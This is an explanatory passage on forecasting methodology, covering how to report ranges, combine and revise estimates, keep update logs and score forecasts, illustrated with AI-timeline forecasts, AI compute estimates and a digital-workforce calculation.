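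A common objection is that choosing the futures implicitly brings probabilities back in. The 72% is a share of simulated outcomes, and it would have been different if the researchers had included more dry futures. In the electricity example, two of the nine futures (22%) exceed 100 million, but the distribution gives that outcome a 12% probability. Leaving a future out in effect gives it zero probability. If the company added a future in which demand rises too fast to build in time, reserving a site would cost $52 million in that future, a regret of $42 million, and building now would have the smallest maximum regret. Deciding whether to include that future requires judging whether it is likely enough to matter.

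The objection is right that the method doesn't eliminate probabilities, but the method does make them easier to judge. Without the third plan, the company has to decide whether the chance of a very large workforce is above or below 20%, and its three figures fall on both sides of that threshold. With the third plan, it mainly has to decide whether the chance is above 5%. The company also considers probabilities only after the analysis has shown which ones the decision depends on.

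### Reporting the result

A report should give no more digits than the range supports. When the high end of a range is more than ten times the low end, one significant digit is enough, so 22,821,773 workers becomes "about 20 million". Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's chips, 1.1 million with a range of 0.8 to 1.4 million, can keep two digits. Rounding should come last, because rounding the two midpoints first, to 30 trillion tokens a day and 1 million tokens per workday, would give 30 million workers, almost a third more than the unrounded calculation gives.

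Probabilities need finer steps near the ends of the scale. Steps of five or ten percentage points are fine around the middle, but going from 1% to 2% doubles an expected loss, and rounding 0.2% to zero treats a very unlikely event as impossible.

A convenient summary gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which show both the central estimate and the uncertainty around it. These are the values that the true figure has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below. For the digital workforce, they are about 4 million, 20 million and 100 million. The outer two make an 80% range, which is narrower than the 90% ranges used so far, so each range needs a label stating its probability.

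Readers also need to know which inputs rest on evidence. For Epoch AI's estimate of tokens per day, the labels might look like this:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages a day, June 2025 | 2.63 billion | Reported count |
| ChatGPT messages a day, September 2025 | 4 billion | Extrapolated from the trend |
| Tokens per message | 4,000 | Assumed |
| OpenAI's chips, in H100-equivalents | 1.1 million | Estimated from press reports |
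| Share of maximum speed that the chips achieve | 5% to 30% | Assumed |

Without the labels, "4 billion messages times 4,000 tokens" looks like two facts.

The last item is anything the estimator believes but the model leaves out. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases only some of its parameter values on data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses", which readers can change on a website. The forecasters give their own overall views next to the model's results. With Lifland's parameters, the median date for AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because the model probably had flaws nobody had found and because a shortage of training data, which the model did not treat separately, might slow progress.

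Lifland's first reason came from experience. The group's previous model had predicted December 2028 for a similar milestone, and he had forecast 2030 instead because he distrusted it. By December 2025 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the new model had been tested more. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085 and published a list of all the adjustments he had considered. The group has since moved its forecasts earlier.

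Kokotajlo adjusted the same model differently. He kept its median but widened the range in both directions, partly because he intuitively expected earlier dates than the model gave. He also mentioned private information, which readers could not assess, that favoured shorter timelines.

Estimators can calculate this kind of adjustment. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that the digital-worker model is wrong in a way they haven't thought of, and in that case would make the distribution three times as wide on a logarithmic scale. The median stays at about 20 million, but the 10th percentile falls from 4 million to 3 million and the 90th rises from 100 million to 200 million. The report should label both the 20% and the factor of three as guesses.

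Forecasters can also use an outside adjustment to reach the answer they already wanted. Printing the model's figure beside the final one makes this easier to detect. A reader who thinks Lifland was too cautious about unknown flaws can see that his judgment added about a year and a half, and can subtract some of that.

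## Revising the numbers when evidence arrives

An estimate can change because the world has changed, because someone has measured a parameter better, or because the model was wrong. Each reason calls for different arithmetic. An estimator who confuses them may narrow a range that should have widened, or treat a corrected mistake as a change in the world.

### When the world has moved

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was that OpenAI had 480,000 H100-equivalents for running its models. Epoch AI later reported that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year and was using about half of them, roughly 870,000, to run models. That is about 1.8 times the earlier figure.

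If each chip generates as many tokens as before, tokens per day rise by the same factor, from 31.6 to 57 trillion. The midpoint for the digital workforce rises from 23 million to about 41 million, and the 90% range moves from 2.8–186 million to 5–337 million. The high end is still 66 times the low end.

The range stays as wide because most of the uncertainty comes from how fully the chips are used and how large GPT-5 is, which outsiders don't know. The new chip total could be off by a factor of about 1.3 either way, while tokens per day could be off by a factor of 3.2. Knowing the exact number of chips would reduce the half-width of the tokens-per-day range only from 0.50 to 0.49 orders of magnitude.

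Most of the change in chips seems to be growth, with only a small correction. Epoch AI's new figures show OpenAI growing from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during 2025. At a steady growth rate, it would have had about 1.2 million at the start of October, within the 0.8 to 1.4 million range that Epoch AI gave at the time. The old figure was good for its date, so the estimator should keep it as evidence that the first estimate was sound and add the new figure on a dated line below it.

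The new midpoint is also a year old. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If its capacity for running models tripled too, the midpoint would be about 124 million, before allowing for any increase in the tokens each chip generates.

Raising the workforce estimate from 23 to 41 million matters to the electricity company deciding whether to build extra capacity, because it doubles the chance that the workforce exceeds 100 million, from 12% to 24%. Once that chance is above 20%, building is cheaper on average than doing nothing. Reserving a site is still the cheapest plan on average, as it is at any chance between about 5% and 67%.

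### When someone measures a parameter better

Now go back to the original midpoint of 23 million and suppose that a new study measures tokens per workday. It finds 3 million and is uncertain by a factor of 3, so its 90% range is 1 to 9 million. The estimator already had a range of 0.24 to 8 million, with a midpoint of 1.39 million. The formula that Karnofsky used for charities combines the two, working on logarithms (base 10):

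1. Write down the midpoints and half-widths. They are 6.14 and 0.76 for the original range, and 6.48 and 0.48 for the study.
2. Give each a weight of one divided by its half-width squared. The weights are 1.72 and 4.39, so the study gets 72% of the total.
3. Move the midpoint 72% of the way towards the study. The result is 6.38, or about 2.4 million tokens.
4. Add the weights, take the square root and divide one by it. The new half-width is 0.40, a factor of about 2.5, so the new range is 0.95 to 6.1 million.

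Dividing 31.6 trillion tokens a day by 2.4 million gives about 13 million workers, with a range of 3 to 58 million. The high end is now about 19 times the low end.

| Change to the estimate | Midpoint, millions | 90% range, millions | Chance of exceeding 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 2.8 to 186 | 12% |
| More chips | 41 | 5 to 337 | 24% |
| Study of the workday | 13 | 3 to 58 | 1% |
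| Both | 24 | 5 to 104 | 5% to 6% |

Making both changes brings the midpoint almost back to where it started. Someone who tracked only the midpoint would miss that the estimate now has a larger workforce, more tokens per worker, and a much narrower range. Reserving a site is still the company's cheapest plan, but only narrowly, because a 5% to 6% chance is close to the point at which doing nothing becomes cheaper.

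### When the evidence conflicts

A weakness of the formula is that it always returns a narrower range than either input, even when the inputs contradict each other. If the study had found 60 million tokens, again to within a factor of 3, the combined estimate would be 21 million, with a range of 8 to 53 million. That range is just as narrow as before, but it starts where the original range ended and stops short of the study's 60 million.

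A quick check catches this. If both ranges are well calibrated and measure the same thing, the gap between their midpoints should have a half-width of √(0.76² + 0.48²) = 0.90 powers of ten, so the midpoints should differ by more than a factor of 8 only one time in ten. They differ by a factor of 43, and a gap that large should occur about three times in a thousand. It is much more likely that the two numbers describe different things. The study may have counted the text that the models read as well as the text they wrote, or covered only very long software projects. The estimator should widen the range until they find out why the numbers differ.

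In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Two groups' computer models had given roughly 2°C and 4°C, and the committee widened that range by half a degree at each end. The IPCC has since assessed the same quantity repeatedly.

| Assessment | Range | Best estimate |
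|---|---|---|
| Charney committee, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | None |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4°C | 3°C |

The panel repeated the 1979 range in 1995 and 2001, narrowed it in 2007, and widened it in 2013. By then, better records of how much the air and oceans had warmed had produced estimates around 2°C, while other evidence still pointed to about 3°C. Because of this disagreement, the panel lowered the bottom of its range and gave no best estimate. Averaging the estimates with the formula would have pulled the result below 3°C and narrowed the range.

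Later research explained much of the disagreement. The oceans had warmed unevenly, and parts of the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean had hardly warmed. Low clouds over this cool water reflect sunlight, which held back warming, probably temporarily. The measurements were sound, but the estimates of long-run warming based on them had not accounted for this effect.

Sherwood and colleagues (2020) then combined three lines of evidence: the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming measured since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. They gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C, which stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C under reasonable changes to their assumptions. Over 42 years, the high end of the official range fell from three times the low end to 1.6 times.

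A forecaster should expect new evidence to reduce uncertainty on average, but not every time. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would make its forecasts of automated coding more certain, the project replied that it should on average, or else something was wrong with its method. It added that its uncertainty might grow if progress looked slower than expected, because the remaining probability would spread over more distant years.

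### When the model was wrong

The AI Futures Project's own forecasts moved a long way in December 2025, mostly because the group corrected its model. With Lifland's median parameters, the April 2025 model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 on the accelerating curve. The new one put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference:

| Reason for the later date | Approximate delay |
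|---|---|
| A smaller speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Lower projections of computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

The first row is mainly about diminishing returns. The old model implied that if AI doubled the speed of software research, progress would stay twice as fast for good, even though discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out. The forecasters hadn't noticed that they were assuming this. Only 0.6 years of the five came from AI systems' time horizons growing more slowly than the old parameters had predicted.

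In the comments on the announcement, one reader wrote that they trusted the group less after such a drastic slowdown. A physician praised the group for changing its conclusions when the structure of the model improved, without waiting for new data. The first reader had mistaken a correction for a slowdown in AI, but was right to trust the old model less. The new model gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date, so the old forecast should have included much more uncertainty to allow for errors in the model's design.

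The next revision moved the forecasts earlier instead of later. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, to mid-2030. Part of the change came from new data. METR had released an improved version of its time-horizon tests, and new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

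Another part was a changed guess. Kokotajlo had thought that automated coding would require AI to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years. He lowered this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, that brings the date forward by roughly six months. No measurement determines the right threshold, so readers can't check this step as they can check the doubling time.

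By August 2026 the AI Futures Project's dates had moved only slightly earlier. The group had become more confident because its three methods agreed, though it noted that its members might have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their views. It also changed what it was forecasting. Its documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for government action and other non-technical slowdowns, but the group had not thought much about this, and some members had assumed there would be no such slowdowns. From August, all the forecasts assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. A change like this can move a date even if nobody has learned anything, so the old and new figures are not strictly comparable.

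### Grading a scenario as it unfolds

The group has also tested its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, against events. The method is to write a detailed, dated story, wait, measure how fast events are moving compared with the story, then stretch or compress the remaining dates. This separates whether events are following the expected path from how quickly they are following it, which a single forecast mixes together.

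The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. On one test of software skills, the scenario had predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's year of runaway progress would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

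The 65% depends on how the grader averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the group averaged within categories first to keep those seven from dominating. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%, but it had also dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025. Since the software test was one of the slowest items, some of the apparent acceleration may have come from changing the list.

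An error in the original forecast also made it harder to grade. Coding time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph the group had published by mistake. Anyone who wants to grade a forecast later needs to save the exact numbers behind it.

### A result the model had nearly ruled out

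The November 2026 forecasts were a response to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and to its guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had therefore sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). On this measure, actual progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, although his parameters implied the fastest progress among the forecasters.

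Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping the model and discarding every simulated future that did not match the new figure. This applies Bayes' rule to a simulation, since the remaining futures show what the model implies given the evidence. In those futures, the median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers was February 2027. When they also required the futures to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because this implied slower growth than in most of the futures that matched only the November figure.

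Filtering can't reveal that the model has the wrong form. If fewer than 4% of the runs survive, the new forecast rests on unusual combinations of parameters. In the typical surviving run, AI systems were as good as a median human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments by September 2026. Outsiders can try to check whether that is true. Lifland and colleagues also looked into why the model had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusion.

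A surprise of this size should reduce confidence in the model itself. Suppose somebody thought there was an 80% chance that the model had the right form, and that some rival model gave the speed-up a 30% chance. The chance that the original is right falls to

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 35%

The estimator should then rely more on other methods. Lifland and colleagues' simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and all the forecasters concluded that the AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. But most of these extrapolations start from reports by or about Anthropic, such as its staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them, so an error in those reports would affect several methods at once.

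Critics disagreed about whether people had changed their forecasts too much or just too late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the forecasts had moved in the right direction, but that many people were only making changes they should have made months earlier, since AI companies' own statements about their pace had been available all along. He also worried that some were overreacting, and put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

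Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then grew less comfortable with them. He argues that they are evidence only about the automation of AI research. People who doubt that superintelligence will follow quickly usually doubt a later step, in which AI that excels at research must also learn to excel at everything else. METR's new figure contains no information about that step, so it gives them no reason to change their minds.

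### Deciding in advance what would change the estimate

Writing down beforehand what evidence would move an estimate, and in which direction, makes it harder to interpret news to fit existing beliefs. Kokotajlo published such a list in December 2025. If time horizons kept growing at the same pace, he would shorten his forecast, though he thought growth would more likely than not slow within a year or two. He would also shorten it if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and lengthen it if revenue grew twofold or less. If good data on coding uplift appeared, he might rebuild the model around it.

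His later changes mostly followed the list. The horizon trend continued, and he shortened his forecast in April. In August the group adopted coding uplift as its preferred method. The lower threshold for automated coding was not on the list, which is one reason to treat that change with more caution.

A useful list covers results in both directions and gives the probability of each. For the digital workforce, an estimator might write that a careful study has a 90% probability of putting the workday between 170,000 and 11 million tokens. This range comes from the factor-of-8 check around the midpoint of 1.39 million, for a study accurate to within a factor of 3. The estimator would take the weighted average if the result fell within the range and examine the model if it didn't.

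### How far and how often to move

The best evidence on updating habits comes from *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2020), which analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on nearly 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps. Less accurate forecasters tended either to restate their first forecast or to make rare, large changes.

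Making small, frequent updates may partly be a sign of skill rather than its cause. Forecasters who made small changes did better because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction. Frequent updaters improved over time and looked at more information. A poor first forecast still needs a large correction, and someone who splits it into small steps will be wrong for longer.

Small updates are a problem when they all go in the same direction, because a forecast should not drift predictably. If the electricity company's managers put the chance of a very large workforce at 12%, and think the next chip figures are equally likely to raise it to 24% or leave it at 12%, their estimate should already be 0.5 × 24% + 0.5 × 12% = 18%. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is.

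Kokotajlo came close to breaking this rule in December 2025. He kept his median at the model's date but wrote that he expected to shift towards somewhat shorter timelines in his next update, within one to three months. That update did shorten his median, by about a year and a half. The rule applies strictly only to probabilities, and a median date can drift without any mistake if the forecaster expects many small moves one way and a few large ones the other. But someone who expects to shorten a forecast should at least ask why they haven't already done so.

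Forecasters can also overreact to evidence, so that their estimates swing back and forth. If a forecaster updates correctly, the squared changes in a probability add up, on average, to no more than p × (1 − p), where p is the starting probability. For a starting probability of 20%, the limit is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A forecaster who goes from 20% to 50%, back to 20%, up to 50% and back again has squared changes totalling 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, more than twice the limit. This could happen once through bad luck, but a forecaster who does it habitually is reacting to noise.

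### Counting each piece of evidence once

A single study can reach an estimator as a paper, a newspaper story and a colleague's opinion. If the estimator applies the workday study twice, the range becomes 1.3 to 5.4 million tokens instead of 0.95 to 6.1 million, although the estimator has learned nothing new.

A model can also count the same evidence twice. Claude Opus 4.6 influenced Kokotajlo's April forecast both through the faster trend in time horizons and through the lower threshold. Counting it twice is legitimate only if he was impressed by something the time-horizon score had missed.

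Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) shows how one finding can change several parameters by different amounts. He splits the feedback loop of AI improving AI into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's finding changed his view of the first stage a lot but the second only a little, because a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back, but doesn't rule out a shortage later.

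How much to revise the third stage depends on the first. Someone who doubts that AI labour caused the speed-up has to explain it by concluding that research effort produces more progress than they had thought. If they credit AI labour with nearly all of the speed-up, they have little reason to raise the third stage. Raising both stages by the full amount would count the same speed-up twice.

### Keeping a log

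The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the two main forecasters' median dates for AI that can match or beat the best human specialists at nearly any intellectual work.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
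| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland shortened his forecast five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, counting a move to 2035 in mid-2024. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen one time in 16, so he was probably moving too slowly. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted short forecasts because he thought people who work on AI safety are inclined towards them. In his 2022 note, he explains that he shortened his forecast because he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. He writes that he no longer remembers exactly why he made the two 2024 changes before December, though he thinks spending time around people with shorter timelines contributed to the second.

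That matters because the two forecasters' estimates were 31 years apart in 2021 and only three years apart by April 2025. If both had reacted separately to the same events, their convergence would be fairly good evidence. If one had partly absorbed the other's opinion, it would be much weaker evidence. Without recorded reasons, nobody can tell how much each process contributed.

A log entry needs the date, the old and new values, the reason for the change, and whether the world changed, a measurement improved or the model was revised. The log also has to track the same statistic throughout. When the group published its new model, several newspapers compared its median with the most likely year given in April 2025, which was 2027. They also attributed results from Lifland's parameters to Kokotajlo, whose own median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

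A written scenario is harder to revise than a spreadsheet. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the group could easily adjust the scenario's figures for computing power after writing it, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of it. By the time the group published, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028, but the scenario kept its original dates. In a spreadsheet with one cell for each parameter, changing an input takes almost no effort and updates the answer.

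## Checking the estimates against what happened

Once the true values are known, an estimator can score the old ranges in the log. The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of ranges that contained the true value. Used alone, it rewards very wide ranges, which almost never miss, and it treats a miss by 1% the same as a miss by a factor of a thousand.

### Scoring a range

The interval score adds the width of a range to a penalty for missing, so lower is better. For a 90% range it is

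width + 20 × (distance from the truth to the nearer end, if the truth is outside)

The multiplier of 20 makes it best to give the 90% range you actually believe. Raising the high end slightly adds that amount to the width for certain, and reduces the penalty for a miss by 20 times that amount if the truth lies above the range. On average, the two effects balance when the truth has a one in 20 chance of being above the range, which is the chance the high end of a 90% range should leave. For a 50% range the multiplier is 4.

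The interval score uses only the two ends of a range. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole distribution. For any threshold y, the distribution gives a probability F(y) that the quantity is at or below y, and the Brier score can grade that probability. The CRPS adds up these grades over every threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − I(y))² dy

Here I(y) is 0 for thresholds y below the true value and 1 for thresholds at or above it. For a Monte Carlo simulation, the CRPS is the average distance between the draws and the true value, minus half the average distance between pairs of draws. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

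Suppose OpenAI revealed that, on the date of Epoch AI's estimate, its chips could generate 50 trillion tokens a day. The table scores three 90% ranges on a base-10 logarithmic scale, treating each as lognormal.

| Range, tokens per day | Contains the truth? | Interval score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 trillion | Yes | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| 10 to 30 trillion | No | 4.9 | 0.38 |
| 1 billion to 1 quintillion | Yes | 9.0 | 0.64 |

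The middle range is 0.48 orders of magnitude wide and misses by 0.22, so its interval score is 0.48 + 20 × 0.22 = 4.9. The absurd range has a perfect hit rate but the worst score on both measures.

A CRPS of 0.12 is the same score as a single guess would get if it were wrong by a factor of 10^0.12, or about 1.3. The midpoint of the best range, 31.6 trillion, is wrong by a factor of 1.6, so the range scored better than its midpoint would have alone. The logarithmic scale also makes errors in different parameters comparable. On an ordinary scale, an error of a few trillion tokens would be far larger than any error in the number of chips.

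### When the answer is decades away

Some parameters can be checked long before the final answer is known. Epoch AI's 2025 range for OpenAI's chips contained the number implied by Epoch's later figures, so the range's interval score equals its width, 0.24. But Epoch produced both the range and the later figures, so this is weaker evidence than a figure from OpenAI would be.

Conditional forecasts can also resolve early. In the earlier question tree, at the end of 2027 the forecaster can score the 40% chance that a company doubles its chips. If the company does double them, a year later the forecaster can score the 50% chance of 100 million digital workers. The 10% given for the other case is never scored, because its condition wasn't met. Forecasters therefore need to make many conditional forecasts, especially if the conditions are unlikely.

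Near-term indicators are useful only if people with different long-range views expect different results. If one person expects 100 million digital workers in 2035 and another expects 5 million, but both predict 60 trillion tokens a day next year, next year's count can't be evidence for one view over the other.

An indicator can also fail to reflect changes in the thing it is meant to track. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the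 same loss while scoring 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities.

### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

The best long-range records come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' forecasts of world politics in 1988 and 1997. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored these forecasts over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster over time on topics where specialists had no short-run advantage.

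This is some evidence that a short-run advantage can last, but it compares topics and doesn't show that the same individuals stay accurate. The researchers also chose quantities that rarely change, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and a new technology is harder to forecast than those quantities.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included short-term questions as well as the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. When the institute scored the questions that had resolved by 2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and people's accuracy had no clear relationship to how high they thought the extinction risk was. So the short-run results give no reason to prefer one estimate over the other. They also can't show whether short-run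 accuracy predicts long-run accuracy, since the answers for 2100 won't be known for decades.

Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. The experts' probability was nearly four times the superforecasters', but this is only one question. Both groups were too optimistic about some climate technologies, so they did not always underestimate progress.

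### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

More recent forecasts show the same pattern for AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when leaders promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been a good forecast.

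The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

Todd also graded five forecasts that he made for a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

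| Quantity | Todd's forecast | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | 6 hours by end of 2026, range 5 to 9 | On track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Range included the outcome | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
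| Combined revenue of the leading AI companies, per year | $225 billion by end of 2026 | Possibly too high, but within the range |

Todd counts three forecasts inside his ranges and two misses, where both forecasts were much too low. If these were 90% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right only about 8% of the time. If they were 80% ranges, this would happen 26% of the time, so the result would not be surprising.

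Grading forecasts before their deadline finds underestimates first, because a forecast for the end of 2026 is shown to be too low as soon as reality passes it, but can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion a year in combined revenue by the end of 2026. Of Todd's three hits, only the share of work tasks had a final answer in October. Early grading can't explain the FrontierMath miss, which was too large for the last three months of the year to reverse, but it could make the errors look more one-sided than they were.

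Todd says his forecasts were slow because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, and he often chose a number halfway between the two. The midpoint can be a sensible central guess, but the range still has to include both trends. On the two benchmarks, his ranges didn't include the faster one.

He also judged test scores on the wrong scale, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny when it took about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so odds are a better scale across the whole range. A score of 32% is odds of about 0.47 to 1 and 94% is about 16 to 1, so his FrontierMath estimate was off by a factor of 33 in odds.

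Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario predicted faster change than occurred on most measures, but it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Forecasters could be right about revenue and wrong about benchmarks, or the reverse.

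### Outside estimates of training compute

Company disclosures provide another check on estimates of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that papers often don't report this number clearly, so Epoch AI estimates it and records how confident it is. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan's December post put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 operations, including some that set performance records.

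Few outsiders had published ranges for these models. Epoch AI gives ranges for two Claude models, but both date from 2025:

| Model | Central estimate, operations | Range | What Anthropic has disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 | Below 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26, labelled speculative | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Not covered by Kaplan's statement |

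The first range appears to be correct, but the evidence confirming it isn't independent. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Anthropic had told that 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI derived its range from a similar comment about cost, so the agreement mostly shows that its conversion from dollars to operations was reasonable.

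Kaplan's statement doesn't test the second range, since Opus 4 came out in 2025. Even the same statement about a similar model from 2026 would be a weak test. The midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale is 10^26, so a lognormal fitted to it gives an even chance that the true figure is lower. Learning that the figure is below 10^26 would rule out the top half of the range, but it wouldn't show whether the figure is above the low end.

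Vladimir Nesov's estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 series failed more clearly. In a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he recalled guessing that Anthropic first trained the series with about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks several of these models were probably below 10^26, which would make the guess at least three times too high. He gave no range, so the guess can be scored only by the size of its error, which would be at least 0.48 on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

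Nesov then worked out which inputs could account for the miss, and changed several of them by moderate amounts:

- Anthropic may have trained the models in a 16-bit number format instead of an 8-bit one. Chips perform about half as many operations in the same time in the 16-bit format.
- The chips may achieve about 40% of their maximum speed when running the models, where he had assumed 60% to 70%. He had inferred the models' size partly from Anthropic's profit margins, so slower chips imply smaller models.
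- Anthropic may have used about 60 tokens of training text for each of the model's parameters, where he had assumed 120.

Together these changes cut his estimate of the chips used from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. With half as many chips each doing half as many operations, the total falls to a quarter of the original figure, or about 7.5 × 10^25. The new estimate agrees with the disclosure because he chose the new inputs to fit it, so the real test will be the next disclosure.

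Nesov also points out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models. The largest, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Cutting every estimate of Claude's training compute by a factor of four would overcorrect for the models the statement leaves out. Anthropic had also told Mollick in 2025 that future models would be much bigger, so outsiders had good reason to expect higher figures.

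These estimates also affect how other forecasts are scored. Epoch AI has an interactive tool that projects how many models will exceed a given compute threshold over time. Where companies don't disclose a model's compute, any count used to test such a projection will rely on outside estimates. If those estimates are too high, the count will include models below the threshold, and the projection could look accurate because the same error affected both numbers.

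### Few questions, shared causes and selection

Scores like these rest on very little independent evidence. Todd's five questions all depend partly on how fast AI is improving, so one wrong belief about the trend can produce several misses. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of r, n questions count as about n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five questions count as 1.7, and 20 count as only 1.9. Adding more questions about AI benchmarks would barely help. Questions on energy prices or elections would test the forecaster's general calibration but not their view of AI.

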